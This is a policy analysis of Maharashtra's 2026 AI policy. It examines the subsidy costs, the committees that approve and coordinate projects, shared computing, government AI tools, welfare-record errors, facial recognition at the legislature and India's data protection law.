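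The state has less money to spare now than that percentage suggests. Budget documents show that its debt will pass ₹11 lakh crore (₹11 trillion) next year and that it has unpaid dues to contractors (Deshmukh, 2026, in *Maharashtra News*). In June 2025, associations of contractors and engineers put those dues at more than ₹80,000 crore and threatened protests across the state (Thakkar, 2025). They blamed welfare schemes launched before the 2024 state election, including a monthly payment to women that has ₹26,500 crore in the 2026-27 budget. The ₹80,000 crore is the contractors' figure and covers public works, not industrial subsidies, but an AI firm waiting for its subsidy would compete with these contractors for the same cash.

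### Would the investment have come anyway?

A subsidy adds investment only if it changes what a firm does, so the state gains no investment by paying a company that would have built its data centre near Mumbai anyway. If the state pays 20 percent of every project, and a share *p* of that investment would not have happened otherwise, each extra rupee of investment costs the state ₹0.20 divided by *p*. That is ₹0.40 if half of the investment is new, and ₹2 if only a tenth is.

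In *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018), the economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies to estimate this share for the United States. He concluded that typical incentives are decisive for 2 to 25 percent of the projects that receive them. At 25 percent, Maharashtra's capital subsidy would cost ₹0.80 per extra rupee of investment, and at 2 percent it would cost ₹10. American incentives are usually a smaller part of a project's cost than the 36 percent in the example above, so Maharashtra's might sway more firms.

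The Indian evidence is more encouraging, at least for poorer regions. Chaurey (2017), in *Location-Based Tax Incentives*, studied a package that the national government introduced in 2003 for two Himalayan states, Himachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand. New and expanding factories paid no excise duty for ten years and no income tax for the first five, and they could claim 15 percent of their spending on machinery, up to ₹30 lakh. Chaurey compared these states with others before and after the change and found substantial increases in employment, output, fixed capital and the number of factories, with no sign that firms had simply moved from the comparison areas.

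*Place-Based Preferential Tax Policy and Industrial Development* (Hasan, Jiang and Rafols, 2021) is less reassuring about relocation. It examines an earlier national tax holiday for industrially backward districts. The government had ranked districts on an index, so the study could compare similar districts just above and below the cut-off. The tax holiday brought in more firms and jobs, especially in light manufacturing, but some of that activity seems to have come at the expense of neighbouring districts.

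Both of these programmes supported factories in places that had few of them. Maharashtra is offering its AI incentives as one of India's richest states, and Mumbai already has banks, engineers, undersea cables and a large share of the country's data centres. Some AI investors would come without a subsidy. The industrial policy pays more in poorer districts, but this difference does not appear in descriptions of the AI policy. If the AI policy's rates are the same everywhere, much of the money will probably go to Mumbai and Pune, where the state least needs to subsidise investment.

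The size of the firm also seems to matter. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) studied British grants that were quite similar to Maharashtra's capital subsidy and supported firms' investment in poorer areas. European rules periodically changed the maximum subsidy in each area, and the study used those changes to separate the effect of the grants from local economic conditions. Raising the maximum by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment by about 10 percent. The whole effect came from small firms, while large ones took the money without expanding. This is a reason to worry about paying a big data centre operator the full 20 percent.

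Subsidising small firms can also add little to the economy, because they can grow by taking customers from each other. Rotemberg (2019), in *Equilibrium Effects of Firm Subsidies*, studied India's 2006 decision to raise the machinery investment limit for manufacturers eligible for small-firm support from ₹1 crore to ₹5 crore. The newly eligible firms grew, but for products with little international trade, their competitors lost almost as much business as those firms gained. If a restaurant uses a subsidised AI booking system to draw diners from the restaurant next door, it benefits, but Maharashtra as a whole gains very little.

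The best argument for the subsidies is that other states offer them. Large AI investors can choose among several states. In October 2025, Google picked Visakhapatnam, in Andhra Pradesh, for a $15 billion AI and data centre project. Maharashtra could lose projects it wants if it offers no subsidies. That is a good reason to subsidise an investor who is still choosing between states, but not one who has already bought land in Pune.

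The committees could screen for this. The European Union generally requires companies to apply for investment aid before they start work on a project, since a company that has already begun building clearly didn't need the aid to decide. The test is weak, because a firm can apply early for a project it has already decided on, but it takes almost no work to run. The technical committee's reported checks would not ordinarily cover whether the firm needs the money.

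### Should the department that promotes AI approve the subsidies?

The secretary of the IT and AI department is responsible for making the AI policy succeed and, as head of the executive committee, also decides who gets its subsidies. There are good reasons for this arrangement. The department should know more about AI than finance or revenue does, so it is harder to mislead with an ordinary software product that has had a chatbot added. Investors deal with one office. If the subsidies go badly, it is much clearer who was responsible than if six departments had approved them.

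The IT and AI department has more to gain from approving a proposal than from rejecting it. It will be judged on whether the state attracts ₹10,000 crore, and every approval brings that figure closer, even if the project would have come anyway. A rejection saves the state money, but that is the finance department's concern, and the IT and AI department gets little credit for it. Even an honest, conscientious official who believes in AI would lean towards approval.

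Maharashtra's biggest industrial subsidies go through a separate cabinet sub-committee under the chief minister. It approves incentives for large and mega projects, according to TaxTMI, and at its twelfth meeting it dealt with proposals worth ₹1.35 lakh crore. To count as a mega project, a manufacturing project must meet either a minimum investment, which ranges from ₹200 crore to ₹1,500 crore depending on the area, or a minimum number of employees. A big AI investor that qualifies might therefore go to the sub-committee and bypass the executive committee. Ministers can compare an AI project with a steel plant, and they answer to voters. But they are hardly neutral, since Chief Minister Fadnavis promotes investment in Maharashtra at least as energetically as any department does.

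The land audit suggests that seniority alone doesn't solve the problem. The Maharashtra Industrial Development Corporation has a legal duty to promote industry and also decides who gets its plots. The industries minister chairs its eight-member board, according to CAG. The auditor still found cases in which the corporation had allotted plots directly to ineligible applicants, against its own policies. The audit concerned land, not subsidies, and it doesn't prove that the double role caused these mistakes.

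The double role matters more if the executive committee can choose how much subsidy each firm gets. The accounts describe the capital subsidy as a "maximum" of 20 percent or "up to" 20 percent, so unless the full policy contains a formula for setting the rate, officials could give one firm 20 percent and its competitor 10. The Hitavada also uses "up to" for the MSME subsidy, although News On AIR gives a flat 20 percent. If the policy entitles every eligible firm to exactly 20 percent, it makes little difference who heads the committee.

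The simplest remedy would be a limit on the amount the department can approve alone. Ireland's investment agency, IDA Ireland, can approve grants to the foreign companies it recruits, but it needs the government's consent above a certain amount. Maharashtra could similarly leave small, standard awards to the department and require the finance department's agreement for the largest. This would slow down only a few proposals, which would probably account for most of the money.

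An audit after the fact is a weaker safeguard. CAG decides what to audit by considering how much an office spends, how complex its work is, how strong its internal controls are and how much financial power its officials hold. The AI subsidies are a tiny part of the state's spending, so CAG might not audit them for years, though the executive committee's power to approve them is a reason to do so sooner. Departments can also be slow to respond. As of June 2023, the auditor had 10,340 unresolved observations about Maharashtra's departments, according to Free Press Journal. A firm could spend its AI subsidy before anyone settled an audit query about it.

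## AI projects shared between departments

The executive committee will also coordinate AI projects that involve several departments, according to the PTI dispatch in Free Press Journal. Many projects don't need this help. For example, the state's housing authority, MHADA, launched five AI-based services of its own in October 2026, according to Pratahkal's Hindi article "MHADA launches 5 new AI-based digital services" (2026). MHADA builds and allots homes and keeps the applicants' files, so it could act largely alone.

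A phone service that answers farmers' questions in Gondi, a tribal language spoken in the east of the state, would be much harder. The agriculture department knows the crops and would run the service. The tribal development department runs schools in Gondi-speaking areas and could find people there to record speech to train the AI. The IT and AI department might pay for the model and the computing. Any of the three could stall the project, and the tribal development department would do a lot of work while the agriculture department got the credit.

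PTI doesn't explain what coordinating such a project involves. It could mean keeping a timetable and calling meetings, or settling disagreements between departments. The secretary who heads the committee has no authority over other departments' secretaries, so much of the committee's influence will probably come from what it can offer them. A department that wants free computing power or ready-made software has a reason to accept common technical standards in return.

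### Shared computing

The AI policy plans for at least 2,000 shared GPUs, which departments would reserve over the network for the length of a job instead of buying their own. Suppose five departments each need 100 GPUs for two weeks in every quarter. If each buys its own, the state pays for 500 GPUs that stand idle most of the time. If they take turns, 100 are enough, because the five jobs fill only ten of the quarter's 13 weeks. Sharing 100 GPUs doesn't work if all five departments need them in the same two weeks, so someone would then have to decide who goes first.

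It's unclear who else will share the facility. The Hitavada reported in April that all government departments would have access, and a Free Press Journal report added "institutions". A month later, Chief Minister Fadnavis said the facility was for startups, innovators and researchers, according to News On AIR (2026). The state could serve all of these groups, but a startup can't plan around processors that a department may reclaim at short notice.

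Departments may not need much computing power at first. One or two servers with eight GPUs each could probably draft letters and summarise files for a few hundred officials at once. Training a new model or transcribing years of recorded speech takes far more. If the departments mostly want help with paperwork, startups and universities could use most of the 2,000 GPUs without causing a shortage.

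The press accounts do not give the facility's cost or specify whether the state will buy or rent the GPUs. Buying 2,000 high-end processors would probably cost ₹500 crore or more, not including the building and power supply. The IndiaAI Mission has offered GPUs at a subsidised ₹65 an hour. At that rate, running 2,000 continuously for a year would cost about ₹114 crore. Renting is the safer choice while demand is uncertain, since the state could start with 200 and add more.

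In late May, Fadnavis said the state "is creating" the facility, and there was no report of it operating by early December. Neighbouring Gujarat already has one. IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026) reported on 23 September that the state's departments, institutions and selected AI startups could use a shared GPU service.

Maharashtra has also opened a shared disaster-recovery data centre in Nagpur, almost 700 kilometres from Mumbai, Swarnim Pradesh reported on 30 November. The centre keeps copies of government systems so that services can continue if the main site fails. Departments that move important work onto shared systems will need that protection, but the centre does not replace the GPUs.

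### The data exchange

The policy's other shared facility is a State AI Data Exchange, where departments would presumably publish datasets for others to use. It would connect to AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's national platform for datasets and AI models. Hindusthan Samachar names AIKosh correctly, but The Hitavada calls it the "AI Fund", probably because *kosh* can mean a treasury or fund. Hindusthan Samachar has "spatial data" where other accounts have local data, most likely also a translation error.

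Of the languages planned for the exchange, Marathi should be fairly easy to cover, because more than 80 million people speak it and the state has decades of official documents in it. Tribal languages such as Gondi and Korku have much less written text, so the state would have to record speakers and pay people to transcribe the recordings. This is a good use of public money because private companies have little reason to do it for a small market.

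The national government is doing some of the groundwork. Its language AI programme, BHASHINI, held a workshop with Maharashtra's Language Department at the state secretariat in September on translation and voice tools for public services, according to Odisha Diary's *Digital India BHASHINI Division Organises Workshop at Maharashtra Mantralaya* (2026). If BHASHINI already has a usable Marathi speech model, the state would do better to spend its money on the languages that BHASHINI handles badly.

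The exchange probably won't carry citizens' personal records, because anything the state shares on AIKosh would have to be non-personal, such as crop photographs or anonymous statistics. Personal records are moving through a separate project, MahaSarathi, which connects departments' databases so that they update each other automatically. Fadnavis reviewed it on the day of the 28 October resolution and said it was nearing its final stage, Swarnim Pradesh reports.

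There is no report that the data exchange has opened. Its success will depend on whether departments contribute useful data. They may hesitate because preparing a dataset takes staff time and sharing it exposes its mistakes to outsiders. The executive committee could require departments to contribute to the exchange in order to use the shared GPUs.

### Maha AI, Indus and MahaIndus

The state has moved faster on software for its own officials. By the end of October it had announced or launched AI tools under three names, with much the same uses:

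| | Maha AI | Indus | MahaIndus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | Announced in June 2026 | Approved for about 2,500 officials by August | Launched on 28 October |
| **Developer** | Not reported | Sarvam AI | Developed with Sarvam AI |
| **Manager** | Not reported | The IT and AI department's commissionerate | Not reported |
| **Uses** | Letters, summaries, analysis, translation | The same, plus policy research and making scanned records searchable | Drafting, summaries, analysis and translation, plus tools for old resolutions, email and tenders |

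Indus and MahaIndus are very likely the same product, with some tools added for the state, since both come from Sarvam and work in 22 languages. Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work* (2026) reports Sarvam's assurance that Indus will run entirely on infrastructure in India and that the state can inspect the systems. Swarnim Pradesh describes a similar arrangement for MahaIndus, in which government data stays in the country and Sarvam does not use it to train models.

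One of the added tools, GR Expert, lets officials search old Government Resolutions and see how later ones changed them. In a case like the lapsed Muslim quota, a reliable search would help officials check whether an order is still in force. Another tool compares and evaluates bids for government contracts. Officials should be careful about using it when Sarvam itself is a bidder.

It is unclear whether Maha AI includes MahaIndus or is a separate product. Deshonnati (2026), a Marathi newspaper, gave its full name in June as the Maharashtra hub for advanced artificial intelligence and said that departments would start using it soon. That sounds like an umbrella for several tools, which may include MahaIndus. But Swarnim Pradesh reported that on 23 October, five days before the launch of MahaIndus, a scientist from the National Informatics Centre presented Maha AI at a conference as a working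 platform on which officials could draft letters and summarise documents. The centre is the national government's IT agency, which builds many of the systems that Indian states use, and it may have built Maha AI separately.

If there are two products, the state will have to maintain both and train people on both. But keeping a second one gives the state a fallback and some bargaining power over Sarvam's prices, which will matter if use spreads. At the Sarvam contract's rate of ₹1,200 per user per month, giving Indus to one lakh employees would cost ₹144 crore a year before tax, more than the reported ₹133 crore yearly cost of the whole IT and AI department. Other departments would then have to pay for their own staff, and some would ask why they can't use the cheaper tool. The executive committee seems the right place to decide this.

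On 15 October, according to Prahaar, Fadnavis ordered the immediate start of the state's digital services platform and said it should be judged by how convenient citizens find it, not by the completion of technical work. At the MahaIndus launch, he told departments to start using the new systems because use would expose their faults. Neither the state nor Sarvam appears to have released the number of the 2,500 officials who open Indus in an ordinary week, which would show how widely it is used.

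### Unreliable records

AI that helps decide who receives a benefit can be useful only if the state's databases are in good order, while drafting tools can be useful even if they are not. The state is already working on AI for benefit decisions. The scientist who presented Maha AI said that work was under way to find duplicate applications for benefits, compare applicants' photographs and alert officials to suspicious entries.

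Vivek Agarwal, a country director at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argues in Governance Now's *India's states hold the data* (2026) that Indian states need to fix their records first. Agarwal opens with PM-KISAN, a national scheme that pays farming families ₹6,000 a year. In July 2021 the government told Parliament that the scheme had paid ₹2,992 crore to more than 42 lakh ineligible farmers, or about ₹7,100 each. This was only around 2 percent of what the scheme had paid by then, but the government had to try to recover it from millions of people, many of whom had presumably spent it.

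The example is five years old and AI didn't cause those errors, but it shows how badly a large benefit can go wrong when it relies on poor-quality lists. Agarwal also cites an estimate by NITI Aayog, the national government's policy think tank, that poor data raises welfare spending by 4 to 7 percent a year. For the ₹26,500 crore that Maharashtra has budgeted for its monthly payment to women, that would be ₹1,060 crore to ₹1,855 crore. The real figure for one scheme could be well outside that range.

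Wrongly denying benefits is harder to detect than wrongly paying them, because an eligible family that receives nothing doesn't show up as a loss in the accounts. Agarwal describes a randomised study by the economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar in the state of Jharkhand, which had begun requiring fingerprint or similar checks for subsidised grain. The requirement made households that had not yet linked their ration card to Aadhaar, India's national identity number, ten percentage points less likely to receive any grain. These households made up 23 percent of the sample.

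Telangana's experience is closer to what Maharashtra is planning. Its Samagra Vedika system compares records from many government databases to screen people who claim benefits. The system listed a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad as a car owner, and the family lost its subsidised rations. After the Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck ration cards it had cancelled since 2016, officials approved 15,471 of the 205,734 applications processed by July 2022, or about 7.5 percent. Agarwal treats this as a minimum for wrongful rejections, which is reasonable if the officials were strict.

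Maharashtra's political leaders accept the general point. Fadnavis said at the India AI Impact Summit in early 2026 that AI must be built on trusted data (Digital India, *AI Must Be Built on Trusted Data, Ethical Governance and Public Accountability*). Agarwal goes further, proposing that each important dataset have a named official who answers for its errors, and that each state have a permanent data body with powers in law, "not a lone officer or a committee that meets twice a year". Maharashtra's steering committee must meet twice a year, though Agarwal doesn't mention the state there.

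States have also agreed with the national statistics ministry to name data custodians by December 2026. There is no report of whether Maharashtra has done so. Naming them would be an easy first step, and the executive committee can't settle a dispute about a faulty record without knowing who is responsible for that record.

AI can also help clean up records, which weakens the case for waiting until they are perfect. Software that compares two lists will find thousands of people who appear in both under slightly different names, a task that would take clerks years. The danger is mostly that officials will stop a payment because of a mismatch instead of having someone check it.

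### How a shared check could work

Ladki Bahin, a monthly payment to women, is an example of where the committees would have a role. The scheme began in 2024 at ₹1,500 a month. At that rate, its budget would cover about 1.5 crore women. The original rules excluded women whose families had an income above ₹2.5 lakh a year, an income-tax payer, a permanent government employee or a car. They also excluded women who already received at least ₹1,500 a month from another state scheme. The department of women and child development runs the scheme but holds almost none of the records needed to check who is eligible.

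The state has already tried comparing them. In July 2025 the minister for women and child development, Aditi Tatkare, announced that it had suspended payments to about 26 lakh recipients after such a comparison, and that district officials would then verify their cases. There is no report that the new AI tools cover this scheme. If the state did add an AI check, it might go like this:

1. **Starting the project.** The women and child development department asks for the check, and the IT and AI department provides the software. The executive committee can adopt it as a shared project, set a timetable and decide whether to use one of the existing platforms.
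2. **Identifying each woman.** One database may list her under her maiden name in English and another under her married name in Marathi. The state's new citizen number, Maha ID, would help, but by late October it had issued only a little over one crore of them in a state of more than 12 crore people. The executive committee can set a common format for names and decide how close a match must be.
3. **Checking for a car.** Vehicle registration is the transport department's business. That department may have other priorities, having just put 61 of its services on the state's new citizen portal. The executive committee can lend it engineers. If it still won't connect its records, the dispute has to go up to the chief secretary, who can give the order even though PTI's list of steering committee members doesn't include transport.
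4. **Checking income.** The revenue department issues income certificates and has a seat on the steering committee. Income-tax records belong to the national government, so neither committee can order anyone to provide them. The state has to ask.
5. **Checking salaries and other benefits.** The state payroll would show which relatives work for the government, and the agriculture department knows which women receive farm support. The executive committee can arrange the technical connection. If the finance department objects to opening the payroll to another department, the steering committee would have to decide.
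6. **Acting on the result.** Someone has to visit the women whom the software flags, and someone has to pay for the visits. The departments also have to agree on whether payments continue in the meantime. These are questions of money and policy, so they belong with the steering committee and ultimately with ministers.

The last step matters most. Suppose 5 percent of the 1.5 crore women are ineligible, and the software catches 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 2 percent of eligible women. It would flag 6.75 lakh ineligible women and 2.85 lakh eligible ones. Almost 30 percent of the flags would be wrong, because eligible women so outnumber ineligible ones that even a 2 percent error rate produces many false flags.

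If officials stopped every flagged payment at once, they would withhold about ₹43 crore a month from women entitled to it. Visiting all 9.6 lakh flagged women first would cost about ₹29 crore, at a guess of ₹300 a visit. Stopping payments to the ineligible ones would save roughly ₹1,215 crore a year, enough to cover the visits in under two weeks. But the saving goes to the state budget, while the women and child development department would have to find the staff. The department could easily decide that it is simpler to suspend payments before checking.

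A senior committee can resolve this kind of dispute in an afternoon, but the steering committee meets every six months. A disagreement that arose just after a meeting could last through six payments, worth a total of ₹9,000 to each woman. The chief secretary can act between meetings, and probably would for a scheme this politically important. A dispute over a small scholarship or a fishing subsidy would be more likely to wait.

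### The higher education department's own committee

Some departments are acting without waiting for the executive committee. The best-documented case is the ten-member AI committee that the Higher and Technical Education Department created in September. Rajnish Kamat, vice-chancellor of Shivaji University in Kolhapur, heads it, and the other nine members are education officials and technical staff.

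The committee's main task is to turn a website that reports education statistics into a system that helps officials make decisions. *Maharashtra Forms AI Governance Committee To Transform Higher & Technical Education System* (Mhamunkar, 2026) describes plans to analyse data on enrolment, exam results and scholarships, and to build an early warning system for errors and irregularities. The committee will also propose pilot projects and ethical rules for AI in the sector. According to Prokerala, it will sit for an initial three years, meet at least every three months and send quarterly reports to the head of its department.

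Most of this fits beside the executive committee's work. People who run colleges are better placed than the IT and AI department to judge whether a sudden fall in enrolment is a real problem or a late data upload. The exception is the duty to standardise data across several platforms, including MahaDBT, the e-Office filing system and the Sevarth payroll, because other departments also use those three.

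Departments could easily clash over when a scholarship student counts as enrolled. The education department might count students only after they register for the semester's exams, because this catches dropouts early. The social justice and tribal development departments, which fund scholarships through MahaDBT, may rely on the yearly admission record. If the education committee changes the shared definition, scholarship students could lose a payment because their college filed a form late. But if every department keeps its own definition, the early warning system will raise false alarms.

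The September resolution partly deals with this. The state government keeps the final decision on purchases, connections between systems and data sharing, so the education committee can only make recommendations on these matters. But Prokerala's account doesn't identify who in the government decides, and the resolution predates the executive committee. The department's own secretary may still make the final decision on most of these recommendations.

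A sensible division would leave education-only projects to the education committee and send anything that changes a shared platform to the executive committee. This may not require another resolution, because the education committee can already invite outside experts to its meetings. Both committees work to a quarterly timetable, so an official from the IT and AI department could attend and identify proposals that affect other departments. That department currently appears to have no seat on the education committee, based on the published list of members.

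## Who checks the risks of government AI

According to Mhamunkar, the education committee must attend to cybersecurity, personal data and transparency in the use of AI, and recommend an ethical framework for the sector. PTI's account of the AI policy's steering, executive and technical committees includes no such duties, only ones concerning direction, money, coordination and eligibility. Free Press Journal's copy of the PTI dispatch does not mention harm to the public, bias, privacy or security.

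This is only weak evidence that the October resolution omits these risks, because an agency reporter could easily have cut a clause on data security from such a short dispatch. But the September resolution shows that Maharashtra's departments do write such duties into their orders and reporters sometimes notice them.

Even without a specific clause, the steering committee has some responsibility for risk because it oversees the whole AI policy, which includes a pillar on ethics. But it can oversee the policy without examining individual AI systems. For example, the chief secretary could confirm that every department had completed its yearly audit without learning that one department's software often confused people with similar names.

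The technical committee is the most likely of the three to look closely at a product, but as far as the reports show, it deals mainly with subsidy requests. A department that buys AI for its own use doesn't apply for a subsidy. The state could therefore examine a firm's stock-control software more carefully than a system that decides who receives a welfare payment.

### The ethical framework and the AI readiness audit

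The yearly AI readiness audit of each department is the only concrete requirement that press accounts report for the policy's seventh pillar, the ethical AI framework. The accounts, including The Hitavada's, do not say what the audit measures, who performs it, who sees the result or when the first round is due. No completed audit had been reported by early December 2026.

The audit's name suggests that it will measure whether a department has the digital records, trained staff and computing power to use AI. A department could have all of these and still use AI badly. In the earlier example of a check on payments to women, the software wrongly flagged 2.85 lakh eligible recipients. Better computers and more training would not protect those women if officials immediately stopped every flagged payment. A small department with poor records might do badly in the audit even if the riskiest AI it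 used was a translation tool.

UNESCO's method for assessing countries' readiness for AI covers laws and social effects as well as infrastructure, and Maharashtra may be using "readiness" in a similarly broad sense. An audit of safety in use would need to establish how often a system is wrong, whether its mistakes fall more heavily on some groups, and how a person can challenge a result. It would also have to assess each system separately, because one department may run both a harmless system and a dangerous one.

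The US state of Maryland has a Responsible AI Policy that defines prohibited uses and sets out procedures for retiring systems that no longer meet the state's requirements. It applies to every AI system that executive agencies use or are considering, and to contractors as well as staff. A readiness audit could find a department unready to start using AI, but it would not necessarily give anyone a reason to switch off a system already in use.

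Who performs the audit will affect how many problems it finds. Departments could assess themselves cheaply, but few would report that their own system was harming people. The IT and AI department knows more about the technology, but it supplies some of the software it would be auditing, including Indus. Outside auditors would be more independent. CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, already lists approved private firms that test government websites for security flaws. The state could hire some of them to audit security, but testing for bias requires different skills.

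If the state doesn't publish the results, a citizen could request them under the Right to Information Act. An office might withhold details that would help a hacker, but it would find it harder to justify withholding a system's error rate.

### Was Maharashtra first?

Tamil Nadu had a separate framework for ethical AI more than five years before Ashish Shelar, Maharashtra's IT and AI minister, said his state would be the first with one. Tamil Nadu released its "Safe & Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy 2020" on 19 September 2020, according to *Comments on AI Policy 2020* (2020) by FSFTN, a free-software group. The group welcomed the attempt to regulate how the state develops and audits AI.

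An order from the Government of Tamil Nadu (2020) describes the policy's method. Officials evaluate an AI system on six dimensions, known together as TAM-DEF:

- how open it is to inspection and audit
- who is accountable for it, and what legal questions it raises
- how well protected it is against misuse
- gaps in people's digital access and in the available data
- ethics
- fair and equal treatment

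The policy also recommends a scorecard, DEEP-MAX, to guide the introduction of AI systems. Inc42's *Blockchain This Week* reported that the state would evaluate all AI systems with both tools before public rollout. The national government's AI website, IndiaAI (2020), called Tamil Nadu the first Indian state with its own AI policy.

Shelar's claim is therefore wrong on any ordinary reading. It is wrong even with the word "separate", because Tamil Nadu devoted a whole policy to safety and ethics, while Maharashtra's framework is one of seven pillars in a plan to attract investment. Rajasthan also acted before Maharashtra. Its January 2026 policy has an ethical and responsible AI framework among its main pillars, according to *Rajasthan AI/ML Policy 2026*, a summary by the Delhi research institute IMPRI.

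Maharashtra may be the first state to require a yearly AI audit of every department, since no account of Tamil Nadu's or Rajasthan's policy mentions one. But Tamil Nadu's approach, as written, has a clear advantage because it checks each system before the public encounters it. In Maharashtra, a department could launch a system the day after its audit and run it unaudited for almost a year.

It is unclear how often Tamil Nadu has used its scorecard. The Government of Tamil Nadu (2024) ordered its new AI Mission to establish guidelines on bias, transparency, accountability and privacy. This suggests that the state still thought it needed more detailed rules four years after its 2020 policy.

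### Facial recognition in the legislature building

Maharashtra's legislators had their own argument about AI risk in June 2026, eight weeks after the cabinet approved the policy. On 22 June, as the monsoon session began, the Marathi newspaper Prahaar reported that from the next day nobody could enter Vidhan Bhavan, the Mumbai building where the legislature meets, without digital face recognition ("No entry to Vidhan Bhavan from tomorrow without digital face recognition" (2026)).

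Facial recognition software turns a photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face. It does the same with a camera image of each person who arrives at the gate, then looks for a close match in its database. An ordinary photograph is enough, so people can be in the database without having sat for a scan.

This was the legislators' main complaint. During a debate on 30 June, Aaditya Thackeray of the opposition party Shiv Sena (UBT) asked how the system had been introduced without the consent of legislators, ministers and former members. Thackeray also asked where the data was, which company handled it and what protected it, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Govt To Set Up Expert Panel Within 30 Days*, a PTI story. Aslam Shaikh of the Congress party said that members had never registered their biometrics in the building, and that if photographs were enough, ordinary citizens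 had reason to worry too.

Yogesh Kadam, the junior minister for home affairs, replied that the matter was outside the state government's jurisdiction because the legislature's secretariat works under the Speaker. As far as he knew, the system used photographs that the legislature already had.

Kadam's point about jurisdiction was sound. The Constitution gives state legislatures their own staff, separate from the government's, so that ministers can't control the body meant to hold them to account. But this separation also means that the yearly AI readiness audit, which covers government departments, probably would not include the system at the legislature's gate. Kadam's remark about the photographs confirmed the objection more than it answered it, because members who gave the legislature a picture for one purpose had not agreed to its use for another.

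It is also unclear whether the system suits a high-security building. Pillai argues in *About Face*, a column for Open Magazine, that a face is easier to get wrong than a fingerprint or a retina, and that facial recognition might work best there as an additional layer of security. Some arithmetic supports using it this way. Suppose the database holds 5,000 faces, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. If it compares a stranger with the whole database, the chance of at least one false match is about 5 percent. If the stranger must first show a pass, and the software compares the face only with the photograph on record for that pass, the chance falls to one in 100,000.

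Pillai has less sympathy for the politicians' privacy worries because their faces are on public display every day. This is partly fair, but Thackeray mostly asked who held the data and how they protected it. Even a famous politician can object to a company keeping a record of when they enter and leave the building.

Nashik district, like the legislature, was trying out facial recognition that month. Nikale's *Nashik To Pioneer Maharashtra’s First Facial Recognition Pilot In Legislative Council Election* described plans to scan voters' faces at polling on 18 June. The voters were mostly municipal councillors. The district's senior administrator led the project, using an app from C-DAC, a national government computing centre. Two authorities in the state thus planned to check people's faces at the door within a week of each other, and neither was a department under the AI policy's audit.

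### The promised expert panel

On 30 June, Kadam also promised that the state would form a committee of specialists within 30 days to prepare standard operating procedures for the use of AI, as Fadnavis had directed. Mhamunkar, in *Maharashtra To Form Expert Panel For AI SOPs Within 30 Days*, reports that the panel was to finish in four to six months and that the state would send the panel's recommendations to the national government for use in a national policy and legal framework.

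The 30 days ended on 30 July. It is not clear whether the state ever formed this panel. Three weeks after the deadline, on 20 August, the Home Department issued a Government Resolution creating a different-looking committee on smart glasses and other wearable devices that use AI, described by Mhamunkar, in *Maharashtra Forms Panel To Frame SOP For Use Of AI-Powered Smart Glasses*:

| | Promised in June | Created in August |
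|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | The use of AI in general | AI smart glasses, camera-equipped spectacles and other wearable devices |
| **Members** | Specialists in the field | One, the senior police officer who heads Maharashtra State Cyber |
| **Deadline** | Four to six months | Four months, so about 20 December 2026 |
| **Recommendations go to** | The national government | The state's Home Department |

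The August committee may be the only result of the June promise. The June debate began with a motion about the misuse of smart glasses and surveillance devices, and Kadam is a home minister, so it would be natural for the Home Department to follow up with a committee on that subject. If no other committee followed, the state has greatly narrowed the task. A police report on smart glasses won't cover how the education department can use AI fairly or Thackeray's questions about the gate. If the state did form the broader panel on time, its report is due between the end of November 2026 and the end of January 2027.

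### The smart glasses committee

The August committee's task is sensible, though limited. Smart glasses can record or livestream a conversation without the other person noticing, and with facial recognition they could identify strangers for the wearer. The officer must assess what the devices can do and the risks they pose in places such as courts, hospitals, police stations, airports and religious sites. The resolution also calls for guidelines on where people can use them and training for security staff.

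The state can apply such guidelines in its own offices fairly easily, for instance by making visitors leave their glasses at the door. It would have more trouble on a public street, because a Government Resolution can't create an offence and police would have to rely on existing law. Kadam told the Assembly that existing laws allow action against people who use these devices to record others secretly. That is true of some recordings, but the privacy offence in Section 66E of India's Information Technology Act covers only images of a person's private parts. Someone who secretly films an ordinary conversation in a hospital waiting room might not be breaking that section.

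A police officer is a reasonable choice to study covert recording, but may have a conflict of interest when writing rules for the police. Delhi's police have used smart glasses at protests, and in August the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to that practice and to their use of live facial recognition. It isn't clear whether Maharashtra's guidelines will apply to officers as well as to the public. The officer is the committee's only member, so nobody on it has the job of asking whether the police should be covered, although the officer could consult outsiders.

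### Duties under national law

Some duties apply to the state whatever its committees do. The most important will come from the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, India's general law on how organisations collect and use personal data. Most of its obligations have not started yet. Anandan (2026), in *India’s GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, says the Act takes full effect on 13 May 2027, and Sharma, in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*, gives the same date for the main rules.

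The Act normally requires either a person's consent or one of a fixed list of "legitimate uses". For a state government, these include delivering subsidies, benefits and services, and performing any function under any law, none of which requires consent, as Anandan notes. The Act's definition of the state includes legislatures, so even in 2027 the Speaker's staff could argue that they need no consent for the cameras at the gate.

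Several further exemptions could apply to state AI:

| Section | What it allows | What it could mean in Maharashtra |
|---|---|---|
| **17(1)(c)** | Drops most duties, and individuals' rights, when the purpose is to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence | Police could use facial recognition with few obligations beyond keeping the data secure |
| **17(2)(a)** | The national government can exempt a state agency from the whole Act, on grounds such as security or public order | The state can't exempt its own police, but could ask the national government to do it |
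| **17(2)(b)** | Exempts research and statistics that don't lead to decisions about a particular person | A study of enrolment trends could qualify, but a warning about one student could not |
| **17(4)** | Lets the state keep data after it has served its purpose | Departments could hold old benefit records indefinitely |
| **17(5)** | For five years, the national government can switch off any provision for any organisation or group of them | Any of the protections could disappear for a particular project |

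The first exemption could be used well beyond police work. A department that uses AI to find duplicate benefit claims might say it is detecting fraud, which is an offence, so most of the Act doesn't apply. That would be a bad reading for routine checks, because most mismatches come from clerical errors or honest mistakes. But Anandan points out that no official has to show the processing is necessary, so the department could adopt this reading without asking anyone.

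If the exemption doesn't apply, the Act requires an organisation that is likely to use personal data for a decision affecting someone to make sure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent. A family that lost its rations because a database wrongly listed it as owning a car could cite this duty. The Act also has a provision close to an AI risk check, which requires organisations that the national government designates as "significant" to take care that their software, including algorithms, is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Maharashtra's departments would have this duty only if the national government designated them.

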